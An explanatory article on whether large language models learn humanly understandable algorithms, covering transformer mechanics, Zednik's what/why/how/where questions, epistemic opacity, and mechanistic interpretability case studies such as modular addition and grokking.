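# How-explanations of large language models, and whether these models learn algorithms that people can understand

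## What a language model is and what could count as its algorithm

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. The program uses an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, then adjusts them in small steps over trillions of predictions to make the right next word more likely.

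A model's developers can read every weight and record every intermediate number the network computes on a given prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to having a perfect map of someone's brain plus an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its researchers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

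Philosophers disagree about whether the missing explanation would be an algorithm, a series of steps that a person could write down and follow. So do interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks. Part of the trouble is that "the algorithm" of a language model can mean several things, and telling them apart requires knowing roughly what happens when a model runs.

### From a prompt to a prediction

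The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

The correct continuation of the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple". The example comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), a study of GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers). Both models are small and old by now, but they are transformers, the design that still dominates. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the network replaces each of the five tokens with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the five vectors through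 its layers. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with the prompt, whereas the weights are fixed once training ends.

Leaving out some normalising steps, each layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $i$ is the position in the prompt and $\ell$ the layer. The term $a$ comes from attention, which moves information between positions. Each position gets a "query" vector, which the network compares with a "key" vector at that position and at every earlier one. Attention then adds a mix of the "value" vectors from these positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The term $m$ comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector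 by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

The vector at "by" starts out with no information about Beats Music, and the MLPs cannot move information between positions, so attention has to bring it over for the model to arrive at "Apple". To find the layers where this happens, Geva and colleagues used an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an internal state or weight, made to see how the output changes. They took about 1,200 prompts per model that the model had completed correctly, and blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the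 right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

The researchers based a three-step account on this and further experiments. First, early MLPs add many kinds of related information to the vector at the subject's last token. When the researchers read such a vector for "Iron Man" as if it were a final one, the top-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Next, information about the relation (ownership, in the Beats case) reaches the last position. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute that fits. The researchers observed this extraction in about 70% of the predictions, so the account does not cover a sizable share of correct answers, even for simple factual prompts.

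Everything so far describes a base model, trained only to continue text. Developers then train it further on curated examples of prompts and good responses, and on human rankings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. Newer "reasoning systems", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them, also use computing power to generate intermediate steps before a final answer. Those steps are text that feeds back into the network as input, so part of a procedure may be carried out in the text itself. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring from the pretraining objective that predicting tokens is all a model does. The objective shaped the model but doesn't specify what the model learned to do to meet it.

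### Three things called "the algorithm"

The learning algorithm is the procedure, written by engineers, that adjusts the weights during training. In its plainest form it is one line:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla \text{loss}(\theta)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient $\nabla \text{loss}$ measures how the loss would change with each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Practitioners use refined versions, and how they work is public knowledge. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program the central part themselves.

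Researchers can know the training rule without understanding what it does over a long training run. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that training behaves like a complex system in the natural sciences, because the outcome is sensitive to the random starting weights and to the data, and each update feeds into the next. Even researchers with full access to a run can be unable to explain its course. They would still not understand how the weights came about even if someone could say exactly what the finished weights do.

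The forward pass is the fixed arithmetic described above, from tokens to probabilities. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) wrote out an entire GPT-style model, including its training and its use for generating text, in under 50 lines of pseudocode. Those lines do not distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, which has random weights and produces gibberish, or a model that correctly names the owner of Beats Music from one that gets it wrong, so calling them the model's algorithm does not settle the question. Filling in the weights would not explain the model's behaviour either. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) accept that the entire network could in principle be written as a single giant mathematical function, but argue that this would be useless for explaining its behaviour in specific contexts.

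The remaining candidate is the learned algorithm, which is the procedure, if there is one, that the trained weights carry out when the model runs. The three steps that Geva and colleagues describe are a proposed part of that procedure. Researchers have got further in small or narrow cases. According to *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), Nanda and colleagues fully reverse-engineered the algorithm that a network had learned for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), and Li and colleagues worked out which of two procedures a language model used to track a series of reorderings.

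An account of a learned algorithm can also be less detailed. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) describes how models pick up a concept from a few examples as a transformation of token vectors, and leaves the components that compute the transformation for later work. Researchers disagree about how far any of this work will extend. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to the debate about linguistics and language models, supports research on model internals but expresses doubt that it will give clean answers about which algorithms "are the real ones".

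### Same answers, different procedures

Why not settle the question by testing the model? Because very different procedures can give the same answers on any finite test. Suppose the test asks for "is" or "are" after three openings: "The key", "The keys" and "The keys to the cabinets". A lookup table with three entries passes. So does a heuristic, a partial rule that gives useful results on some inputs and is silent or wrong on others; here the rule could be to agree with the nearest noun. A general procedure that finds the grammatical subject and agrees with it passes as well. They come apart on new sentences:

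| New opening | Lookup table | Nearest noun | Nearest noun, skipping any after "to" | Grammatical subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamps | no entry | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | no entry | is (wrong) | are | are |
| The key that the guards lost | no entry | are (wrong) | are (wrong) | is |

A large enough collection of heuristics may be very hard to distinguish from a general procedure by its answers, because each time a test exposes one heuristic, another can cover the gap, leaving errors only in rarer sentences. Errors don't rule out a general procedure either, since one that runs on a network with a fixed number of layers may fail on very long or deeply nested sentences. The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. Errors that increase with nesting suggest a general procedure limited by the number of layers, while errors in a sentence as short as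 one beginning "The keys to the cabinet" suggest heuristics.

A pure lookup table is the easiest of these to rule out for a whole language model. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, now known as Blockhead, which holds a conversation by searching a database of all possible exchanges. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token prompts, far too many for a table of them to fit in GPT-J's 6 billion weights. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but, as Millière and Buckner note, they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They also report that models trained only on text in which subject and verb stand side by side still got the verb right when many words came between. This is evidence against the table and the nearest-noun rule, but weaker evidence against a richer set of heuristics.

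Interventions can reveal differences that tests miss. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model could retrieve "Austin" as a stored answer to the whole question, or it could first work out "Texas" and then the capital of Texas. Anthropic's researchers found activity corresponding to "Texas" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so they tested whether this activity mattered by replacing it with the corresponding activity for "California". The answer changed to "Sacramento". A stored answer to the whole question would not have changed this way. The step from state to capital might still be a lookup, since models can combine tables, heuristics and general steps within one answer.

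When researchers trace a behaviour to particular parts of the network in this way, they call those parts a circuit, meaning a set of connected components claimed to perform an identifiable task. Tests of such claims can mislead. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers switched off one component and others took over its function, so a component that normally performs the task may look unimportant. Anthropic says its own method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. No single experiment answers the further question of what must be true of a network for it to carry out one procedure rather than another.

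### Opacity

Philosophers call the developers' predicament epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys described computer simulations as "epistemically opaque" because most of their steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification" (2004, quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). Under his more general definition of 2009, a system is opaque to an agent at time t if the agent "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of the system. Zednik applies this definition to machine learning in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). Zednik takes an element to be roughly a step between input and output, and counts it as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another step or the final output.

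Under this definition, a person can know every weight of a model and still find the model opaque. Networks often represent abstract properties in ways that do not correspond to individual weights, and for many purposes an explanation needs to cite those representations. Opacity also depends on the person, because an engineer who wants to repair a model needs to know different things about it than a regulator who wants to audit it.

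The length of a computation and ignorance of its method are separate obstacles to understanding it. In 1977 Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. The program ran for over a month on 1,834 cases, and no human can check the proof line by line, but its makers knew exactly what it was doing at each point because they had written its method. Duede and Davey ask what would change if a trained neural network judged the same 1,834 cases. We might know which case the network was working on, but not how it was judging that case.

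Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which an agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent to know all the relevant elements. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, better tools can make fewer things essentially opaque. Internal quantities that correspond to no human concept would be a harder obstacle. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses this possibility in connection with Humphreys's later work on deep networks.

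Five views of trained language models differ on what the relevant elements are and whether people can know them. Most concern how-explanations, which describe the internal states and steps that take a system from input to output. The last gives priority to why-explanations, which explain behaviour by what it tracks or what shaped it.

- Models learn algorithms that people can state, and careful study of their internals can recover them.
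- Models can have tacit knowledge of rules, in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense: the system contains no written statement of the rule, but a causal structure that matches the rule guides its behaviour.
- Many partial heuristics do most of the work together, without a single general procedure behind them.
- The weights carry out a definite procedure, but it may be one that no human could understand.
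- The training task and the data explain more of a model's behaviour than its internal steps do.

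## How-questions and why-questions about a trained model

Someone who asks for an explanation of a language model's output may want to know about the model's internal steps, or about the pattern in language that the output fits. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing any system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. In the retelling in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), arithmetic describes the register's task because shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in. How the register adds is a question for the algorithmic level, and whether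 it uses gears or chips is a question for the implementation level.

Zednik turned Marr's levels into four questions for explainable AI, the field that develops tools for making opaque systems understandable. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2021, so its examples predate today's chatbots.

### What, why, how and where

Zednik's main example is a system trained on the records of earlier applicants to estimate the risk of lending someone money. A bank clerk enters an applicant's income, date of birth and home address, and the system returns a number such as 0.794.

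A what-question is about the function $f$ that maps the system's input states to its output states. A complete answer gives the number that comes out for every combination of entries, and it need not mention money or people. A why-question, in Zednik's sense, is about the world outside the system. Answering it means identifying a regularity $f'$ in the environment, here the relation between people's circumstances and the risk of lending to them, and showing that $f$ tracks $f'$. The environment can be where the training data came from or where people use the system.

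A how-question is about the states and transitions that connect input to output:

$$s_{in} \rightarrow s_1 \rightarrow s_2 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_n \rightarrow s_{out}$$

Zednik imagines that the loan system sorts applicants into categories resembling character traits. It might class someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as "foolhardy", and therefore as a risk, even if a bank employee would see nothing unusual in the file. These categories would be intermediate states in the system's learned algorithm.

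A where-question is about the physical components that realise those states, which for Zednik are pieces of hardware. Investigators of a fatal crash may need to find the data a self-driving car was processing just before it stopped working, and a loan applicant may want to know in which country a server stores their records. Ku and colleagues instead put artificial neurons and circuits at Marr's implementation level. A finding about a particular attention head could therefore answer a where-question in their scheme and a how-question in Zednik's.

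Zednik also matches the questions to people's roles. The clerk needs an answer to a what-question, including details such as the date format. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that 0.794 means high risk, and an examiner needs to know whether the system associates foreign birthplaces with risk. Both are asking why-questions, as are the applicant and the earlier applicants whose records the system learned from. Zednik suggests that European data protection law may entitle applicants to know which factors led to a decision, but not how the system represents them, though lawyers dispute how far this right goes. How- and where-questions come mostly from developers, who have to repair and improve the system. Developers therefore have to "look inside" it, in Zednik's phrase, while many other people can find their answers in its environment.

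Roles and questions match less closely than this suggests. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that people affected by a decision may benefit from an explanation that draws on a model's internals even if they have no interest in those internals for their own sake. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects that Zednik considers only what each group needs to know and leaves out social and normative values.

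### "The keys to the cabinet"

Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The head noun of a phrase is the noun that the other words modify, here "keys". The four questions could then have these answers:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What? | After this opening the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A fuller answer would cover many other openings. |
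| Why? | English verbs agree with the head noun of their subject, and the model's outputs track that regularity. |
| How? | The network marks "keys" as plural, brings this information to the last position and raises the probability of plural verbs. |
| Where? | In certain chips in a data centre (Zednik), or in certain attention heads and neurons (Ku and colleagues). |

Describing what a model does seems easier than explaining how or why it does it, but *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) argues that both explanations are difficult without a good description, because researchers wouldn't know which structures to look for inside the model.

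One what-answer can also fit two why-answers. Suppose testers try a thousand openings like "The keys to the cabinet" and "The lamp near the windows", and the model picks the right verb every time. We would expect this if the model tracks the head noun, but also if it tracks the first noun in the sentence, which in English is usually the head noun of the subject. After an opening like "Near the windows the lamp", a model that tracks the head noun would pick "is", and one that tracks the first noun would pick "are". A complete description of $f$ would include that opening, but nobody has a complete description for a language model. Even a complete description might match neither pattern exactly, and people could then disagree about which noun the model tracks imperfectly.

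Zednik illustrates the problem with a story that is probably apocryphal. A network learned to sort photographs of friendly and enemy tanks, but all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network labelled the photographs correctly by detecting the weather.

Suppose that further tests rule out the first-noun regularity and settle the why-answer. Several how-answers remain. The network might copy the plural marking from "keys" to the position of "to", where attention from the last position picks it up. Or the marking might stay at "keys", and attention from the last position might retrieve it directly. Both procedures lead to "are". A researcher could tell them apart by running the model on "The key to the cabinet", saving the vector at "to" after the copying would have happened, and substituting it for the corresponding vector in the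 original run. The output should change to "is" if the network uses the copy, and stay the same if it retrieves the marking directly from "keys".

Studies of real models suggest that such differences matter for agreement. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues examined whether neurons process agreement similarly across different sentence structures, and found both similarities and differences across architectures and model sizes. A how-explanation of one model may therefore fail for another that gives the same answers. It may also cover only some kinds of plural subject. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2*, Africa (2025) isolated a candidate circuit in GPT-2 Small using prompts in which "Alice" takes "walks" and "Alice and Bob" takes "walk". These plural subjects are formed by joining two names,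 so the circuit may not be the one that handles a plural noun such as "keys".

### Heatmaps and interventions

An input heatmap scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output through the network's activations and weights to give every pixel or word a score. Zednik holds that heatmaps give detailed what-answers, because they pick out the parts of the input that the output depends on. They can also answer why-questions when the high-scoring parts resemble something people recognise. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the pixels most responsible for the output "2" together looked like a 2, and a heatmap of the tank photographs would probably have shown clouds.

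A heatmap of "The keys to the cabinet" would be less informative. A top score for "keys" would be evidence against the idea that the model agrees with the nearest noun, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses the head noun or the first noun, because "keys" is both. To tell which, the researcher would have to think of an opening like "Near the windows the lamp" and see whether "windows" or "lamp" scored higher. Zednik adds that networks can track subtle regularities that people have no name for, in which case the high-scoring parts may not resemble anything familiar. Researchers can instead approximate $f$ with a simple formula or a few rules over a limited range of inputs, though this risks oversimplifying it.

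Interventions on internal states are better suited to how-questions. Zednik cites work by Bau and colleagues (2018) on a network that generates pictures of churches. They found units whose activity correlated with trees in the pictures. Switching these units off removed trees, and activating them added trees, without loss of image quality. A developer can use such a result to choose which state to change and predict the effect. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku gave similar evidence about a language model.

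Some techniques read internal states without changing them. Hupkes and colleagues (2018), whose study Zednik also discusses, tested networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could get the answer, −1, by working out the innermost bracket first, or by going from left to right with a running total and flipping plus and minus signs where the brackets require it. After the network has read the 3, the bracket method should have produced −1, and the running total should be 6. The researchers trained secondary networks to read such intermediate values from the activations, and the results fitted the running total better. Both methods compute the same $f$, so the final answers could not have distinguished them. But reading a value from the activations does not show that the network uses it, and Zednik notes that it is unclear how to use this technique to change what the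 network does.

Interventions can show that an internal state affects a model's output without showing what the state represents. Suppose that activating some state makes a model write "are" after almost any opening. The state could represent a plural head noun or a plural first noun. To find out which, a researcher has to vary the sentences and observe when the state becomes active.

### Other meanings of "why"

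Outside Zednik's framework, people ask "why" for several other reasons. Often they want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered that banks were where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all. Philosophers call the unstated alternative a foil.

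To find out how people infer the foil, Besch and Gerstenberg gave 15 short scenarios to four groups of about 50 people. One group chose the foil that a questioner had in mind. The other three groups judged, respectively, what would happen next, what was most similar to what happened, and what could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82, against 0.58 for what would happen next and 0.62 for similarity). When GPT-5.2 did the foil task, its most frequent choice matched people's in 10 of the 15 scenarios.

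The question "Why did the model write 'are'?" also has several possible foils. If the foil is "is", the answer concerns the grammatical number of "keys". If the foil is "were", it concerns tense. If the foil is "hung", it concerns why the model used a form of "to be" at all. Each answer may involve different internal states. Researchers who study agreement commonly fix the foil by comparing the model's scores for the singular and plural forms of one verb.

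Räz denies that every explanation needs a foil. If a loan system were a simple formula with a few variables, we could answer the open question "Why did this applicant get this prediction?" by going through the formula. A language model is too complicated for that, so in practice a contrast helps make the question manageable. Räz adds that the contrast can be with another model or another dataset. For example, a developer might ask why a new version writes "are" where the old one wrote "is".

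Someone may instead be asking how a behaviour arose. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that models learn subject-verb agreement in simple cases early in training, and can do so from about as much text as people encounter. This finding describes part of the behaviour's history but doesn't identify the states that produce "are" in the finished model.

The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished "how" questions about the workings of an organism from "how come" questions about its evolutionary past. In Mayr's example, a warbler starts to fly south when the days have shortened and cold air arrives. It also flies south because it eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter, so evolution favoured birds that left. A "how come" answer refers to the purpose the behaviour serves. Ku and colleagues compare the evolutionary pressures that shape organisms to the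 training objective that shapes a language model. Correct grammatical agreement makes the next word easier to predict, so training should favour weights that produce it.

A behaviour may no longer track the regularity that shaped it. If a bank keeps using its risk system for twenty years, home address may stop predicting repayment as it did in the old records. Those records would still explain how the system came to use addresses, but its estimates would no longer track a regularity among current applicants. There is a separate dispute about how much such explanations from training can achieve.

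### Reasons

We also explain what people do by giving their reasons. In the first version of the paper, Zednik used a game of billiards to separate three senses of "explain". The first explanation is that the eight-ball moved because another ball hit it, and the second is that its motion is a mathematical function of the other ball's motion. The third is the only one that gives an agent's reasons: the eight-ball went into the pocket because Johnny wanted to win and believed that sinking it was the way to do so.

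*From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial…* proposes that AI systems should give reason explanations to a human who stays involved in the decision. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that current methods cannot provide them on either of two main kinds of theory of reasons. On causal or dispositional theories, an agent's reasons involve attitudes about what counts in favour of an action, and it is unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to such attitudes. On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows what made a decision seem good from the decision-maker's own perspective. The explainer must be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision seemed right, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff holds that opaque models and the methods for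 explaining them fail these conditions, and that the methods are better described as providing causal explanations. Talk of reasons could lead users to rely on the models too much.

A copy editor and an interpretability researcher might both say that "are" is right "because 'keys' is plural". The editor is giving a reason, and could also explain why grammar matters in a job application. If the researcher is describing a language model, he or she is reporting a cause or a regularity.

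Graff's argument concerns methods for explaining classifications. Chatbots complicate it because they can answer follow-up questions about their supposed concerns. But Graff requires these answers to be accurate, which depends on the faithfulness of the chatbot's explanation, the degree to which it matches the process that produced the output. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* identifies another difference, which is that people who give a reason for a decision often then regulate their behaviour to fit it, whereas AI explanation systems do not.

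### Does a how-explanation also tell us why?

Zednik's terms are open to an obvious objection, because a how-explanation also answers a causal why-question. Räz's working definition of a scientific explanation is an answer to a why-question, and his standard example is a causal one, that the window shattered because someone threw a rock at it. "The plural marking from 'keys' reached the last position" seems to explain why the model wrote "are" in the same way. On the philosopher James Woodward's influential account, a causal explanation shows how an outcome would change under an intervention, which is what the experiments above test.

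The objection is correct about the word "why", but the distinction still holds because a how-explanation refers to internal states and steps, while Zednik's why-explanation refers to a regularity in the environment. We can know either without the other. The account of the plural marking does not establish whether the model tracks head nouns or first nouns, and the claim that it tracks head nouns does not establish whether the network copies the marking or retrieves it directly.

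Zednik's contrast between looking inside and looking out holds for what an explanation is about, but not for where its evidence comes from. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Zednik counts among the tools for answering why-questions, uses the network's weights and activations. A person may therefore have to look inside a model to discover which regularity it tracks.

The two kinds of explanation also mix in practice. A researcher who labels an internal state "plural subject" is claiming that it occurs with plural subjects rather than, say, plural first nouns. Zednik allows how-explanations in purely mathematical terms, without such labels, but they would be harder for a person to follow. Each label used in a how-explanation needs its own test on new sentences, even if the interventions had the predicted effects.

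Räz sorts explanations by which part of machine learning is being explained and which parts are used to explain it. Explaining a single output in terms of the trained model is one type, whether the question used "how" or "why". Explaining the model's whole input-output function in terms of both the model and the training procedure is another.

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a broader taxonomy with four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies them to research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, and on grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new cases long after it has mastered its training examples. Zednik's four questions show temporal scope least clearly of the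 four axes. One researcher may describe the steps a network performs after grokking, and another may explain why those steps took so long to emerge. Both can be right, because the first account covers a single run of the finished network and the second covers its training.

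## The view that models learn algorithms people can state

The most optimistic of the five views is that training can produce general procedures that work on inputs the network has never seen, and that researchers can recover these procedures by examining the network's internals. Most of its supporters work in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers look for how-explanations, which explain a network by its internal parts and their interactions.

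### Curve detectors and the case for optimism

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed studying neural networks the way biologists study organisms. They looked for circuits in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and described them in the online journal Distill. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook present this work as an example of how discovery proceeds in the life sciences. Olah's team broke a capability down into simpler functions, found the parts that perform each function, and checked the result by rebuilding the whole.

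One of the circuits detects curves. Neurons near the input respond to edges at particular angles, later neurons combine these edges into lines, and still later ones combine the lines into curves. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, yet one sentence can describe what it does. To test whether the final neurons had specialised in a few familiar curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference to the response. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the description. The new network's responses to the same images were very similar to the original's.

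Kästner and Crook want such accounts because nobody can test a network on every input it might receive. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as important would not explain why the model relied on it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows this can expect other labels to mislead the model too.

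Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to expect procedures like this in networks generally. Their argument starts from regularities in the world. A pendulum's positions over an hour, for example, follow from one equation and its starting state. Training data inherit such regularities, and a network that does well on new data must have learned some of them. Its internals therefore have a structure that someone could describe more briefly than by listing its outputs. They conclude that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract, and call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis.

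The hypothesis provides a strict standard for how-explanations. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate states it gives for each layer match the model's activations at that layer. Behavioural faithfulness only requires the outputs to match. If the networks that evaluated bracketed sums keep a running total, an explanation that works out the innermost bracket first would give the right outputs but the wrong intermediate values.

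The argument from regularities shows at most that a shorter description exists, and people may not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They therefore add a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn in order to generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if the conjecture is false. The conjecture does not cover everything a model does, since they accept that models may also memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics.

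Kästner and Crook are instead optimistic because biologists have repeatedly invented concepts for unfamiliar systems, and interpretability researchers can do the same. These researchers also have advantages over neuroscientists, because they know every weight of a network and can precisely make any intervention on it.

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position: We Need an Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, argue that too few researchers look for whole algorithms. They suggest starting with those that computer scientists already know. For example, a model finding a route through a network of rooms might check all rooms one step away, then all rooms two steps away, or follow one path to its end before trying another. The two methods visit rooms in different orders, so researchers can look for the corresponding sequence of internal states. Eberle and colleagues hope to assemble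 a library of simple operations, such as copying a token or detecting a repeated one, which models combine as speakers combine words. They describe the findings so far as largely fragmented. Two have become standard examples, one from a tiny network trained only to add and one from a language model.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30%). The trained network got nearly all the other pairs right, which it could not have done just by memorizing the training pairs.

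According to their account, the network adds by turning around a circle. Suppose that every unit is a turn of 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6°. To add $a$ and $b$, turn by $a$ units and then by $b$ more. Because 113 units make exactly 14 full turns, 120 and 7 end at the same point, and the wrapping around takes care of itself. The number 14 is the frequency, $k$, and the turn per unit in radians is

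$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The network first replaces each input with a vector that contains its sine and cosine at a few frequencies. For one frequency, written $w$ for short, these are $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$, the coordinates of two points on the circle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them according to two standard identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

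$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This gives the point for the sum, although the network has not yet added the two numbers as numbers. Finally, the output weights compare that point with the point for each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The result is 1 if the two points coincide and less than 1 otherwise. The network does this at five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each frequency:

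$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

In the sum 100 + 20 at frequency 14, each unit is a turn of about 44.6°. A turn of 100 units ends at 140.2°, after twelve full circles, and a turn of 20 units ends at 172.0°, after two. The first point has a cosine of −0.768 and a sine of 0.640, and the second has a cosine of −0.990 and a sine of 0.139. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.672 and a sine of −0.741, which puts it at 312.2°. A turn of 7 units also ends at 312.2°, so the answer 7 scores $0.672^2 + 0.741^2$, which is 1 apart from rounding.

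The answer 8 scores 0.712 at this frequency. But 15 scores 0.998, because it is eight units from 7 and eight units are almost exactly a full turn. The network needs the other frequencies to separate 7 from 15:

| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

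For simplicity, the sums give all five frequencies equal weight. Only the right answer gets the full score at every frequency.

Nanda and colleagues found the intermediate quantities inside the network. The output weights use ten directions in the MLP's activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. The identities account for 93–98% of the variance in the values along these directions, and the formula for the score accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

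The researchers also intervened to check that the network uses these quantities. They replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with the formulas the account assigns to them, and the loss rose by only 3% while accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so what the account leaves out was slightly harming the predictions. This is about as close as anyone has come to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, because the account covers the intermediate states as well as the answers.

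The account also supports predictions that nobody could make from the network's answers alone, including which changes to the internals will ruin the answers, which will not, and which mistakes a damaged network is prone to. Without frequencies 35 and 52, the equal-weight score in the example would be 3 for 7 and 2.80 for 15, so a small disturbance could lead the network to give an answer that is off by eight.

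### What the training curve hid

The same network showed grokking. It soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but did badly on the other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Judging by its answers, the network seemed to learn nothing useful for thousands of passes through the data and then suddenly learn to add.

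To test whether the network was memorising the pairs or adding on the circle, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores at each stage of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. The loss should rise sharply if the network adds on the circle, but only slightly if it has memorised the pairs, because memorised answers do not depend on a few particular frequencies.

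During the first 1,400 rounds the network memorised. From then until about round 9,400, removing the frequencies did steadily more damage, although the ordinary loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or the others. The network was building the circular procedure while still answering as before. Its answers to new pairs improved only between rounds 9,400 and 14,000, as it lost the memorised solution. The researchers attribute this clean-up to weight decay, the part of the learning algorithm that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours the solution that needs smaller ones. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint did not grok.

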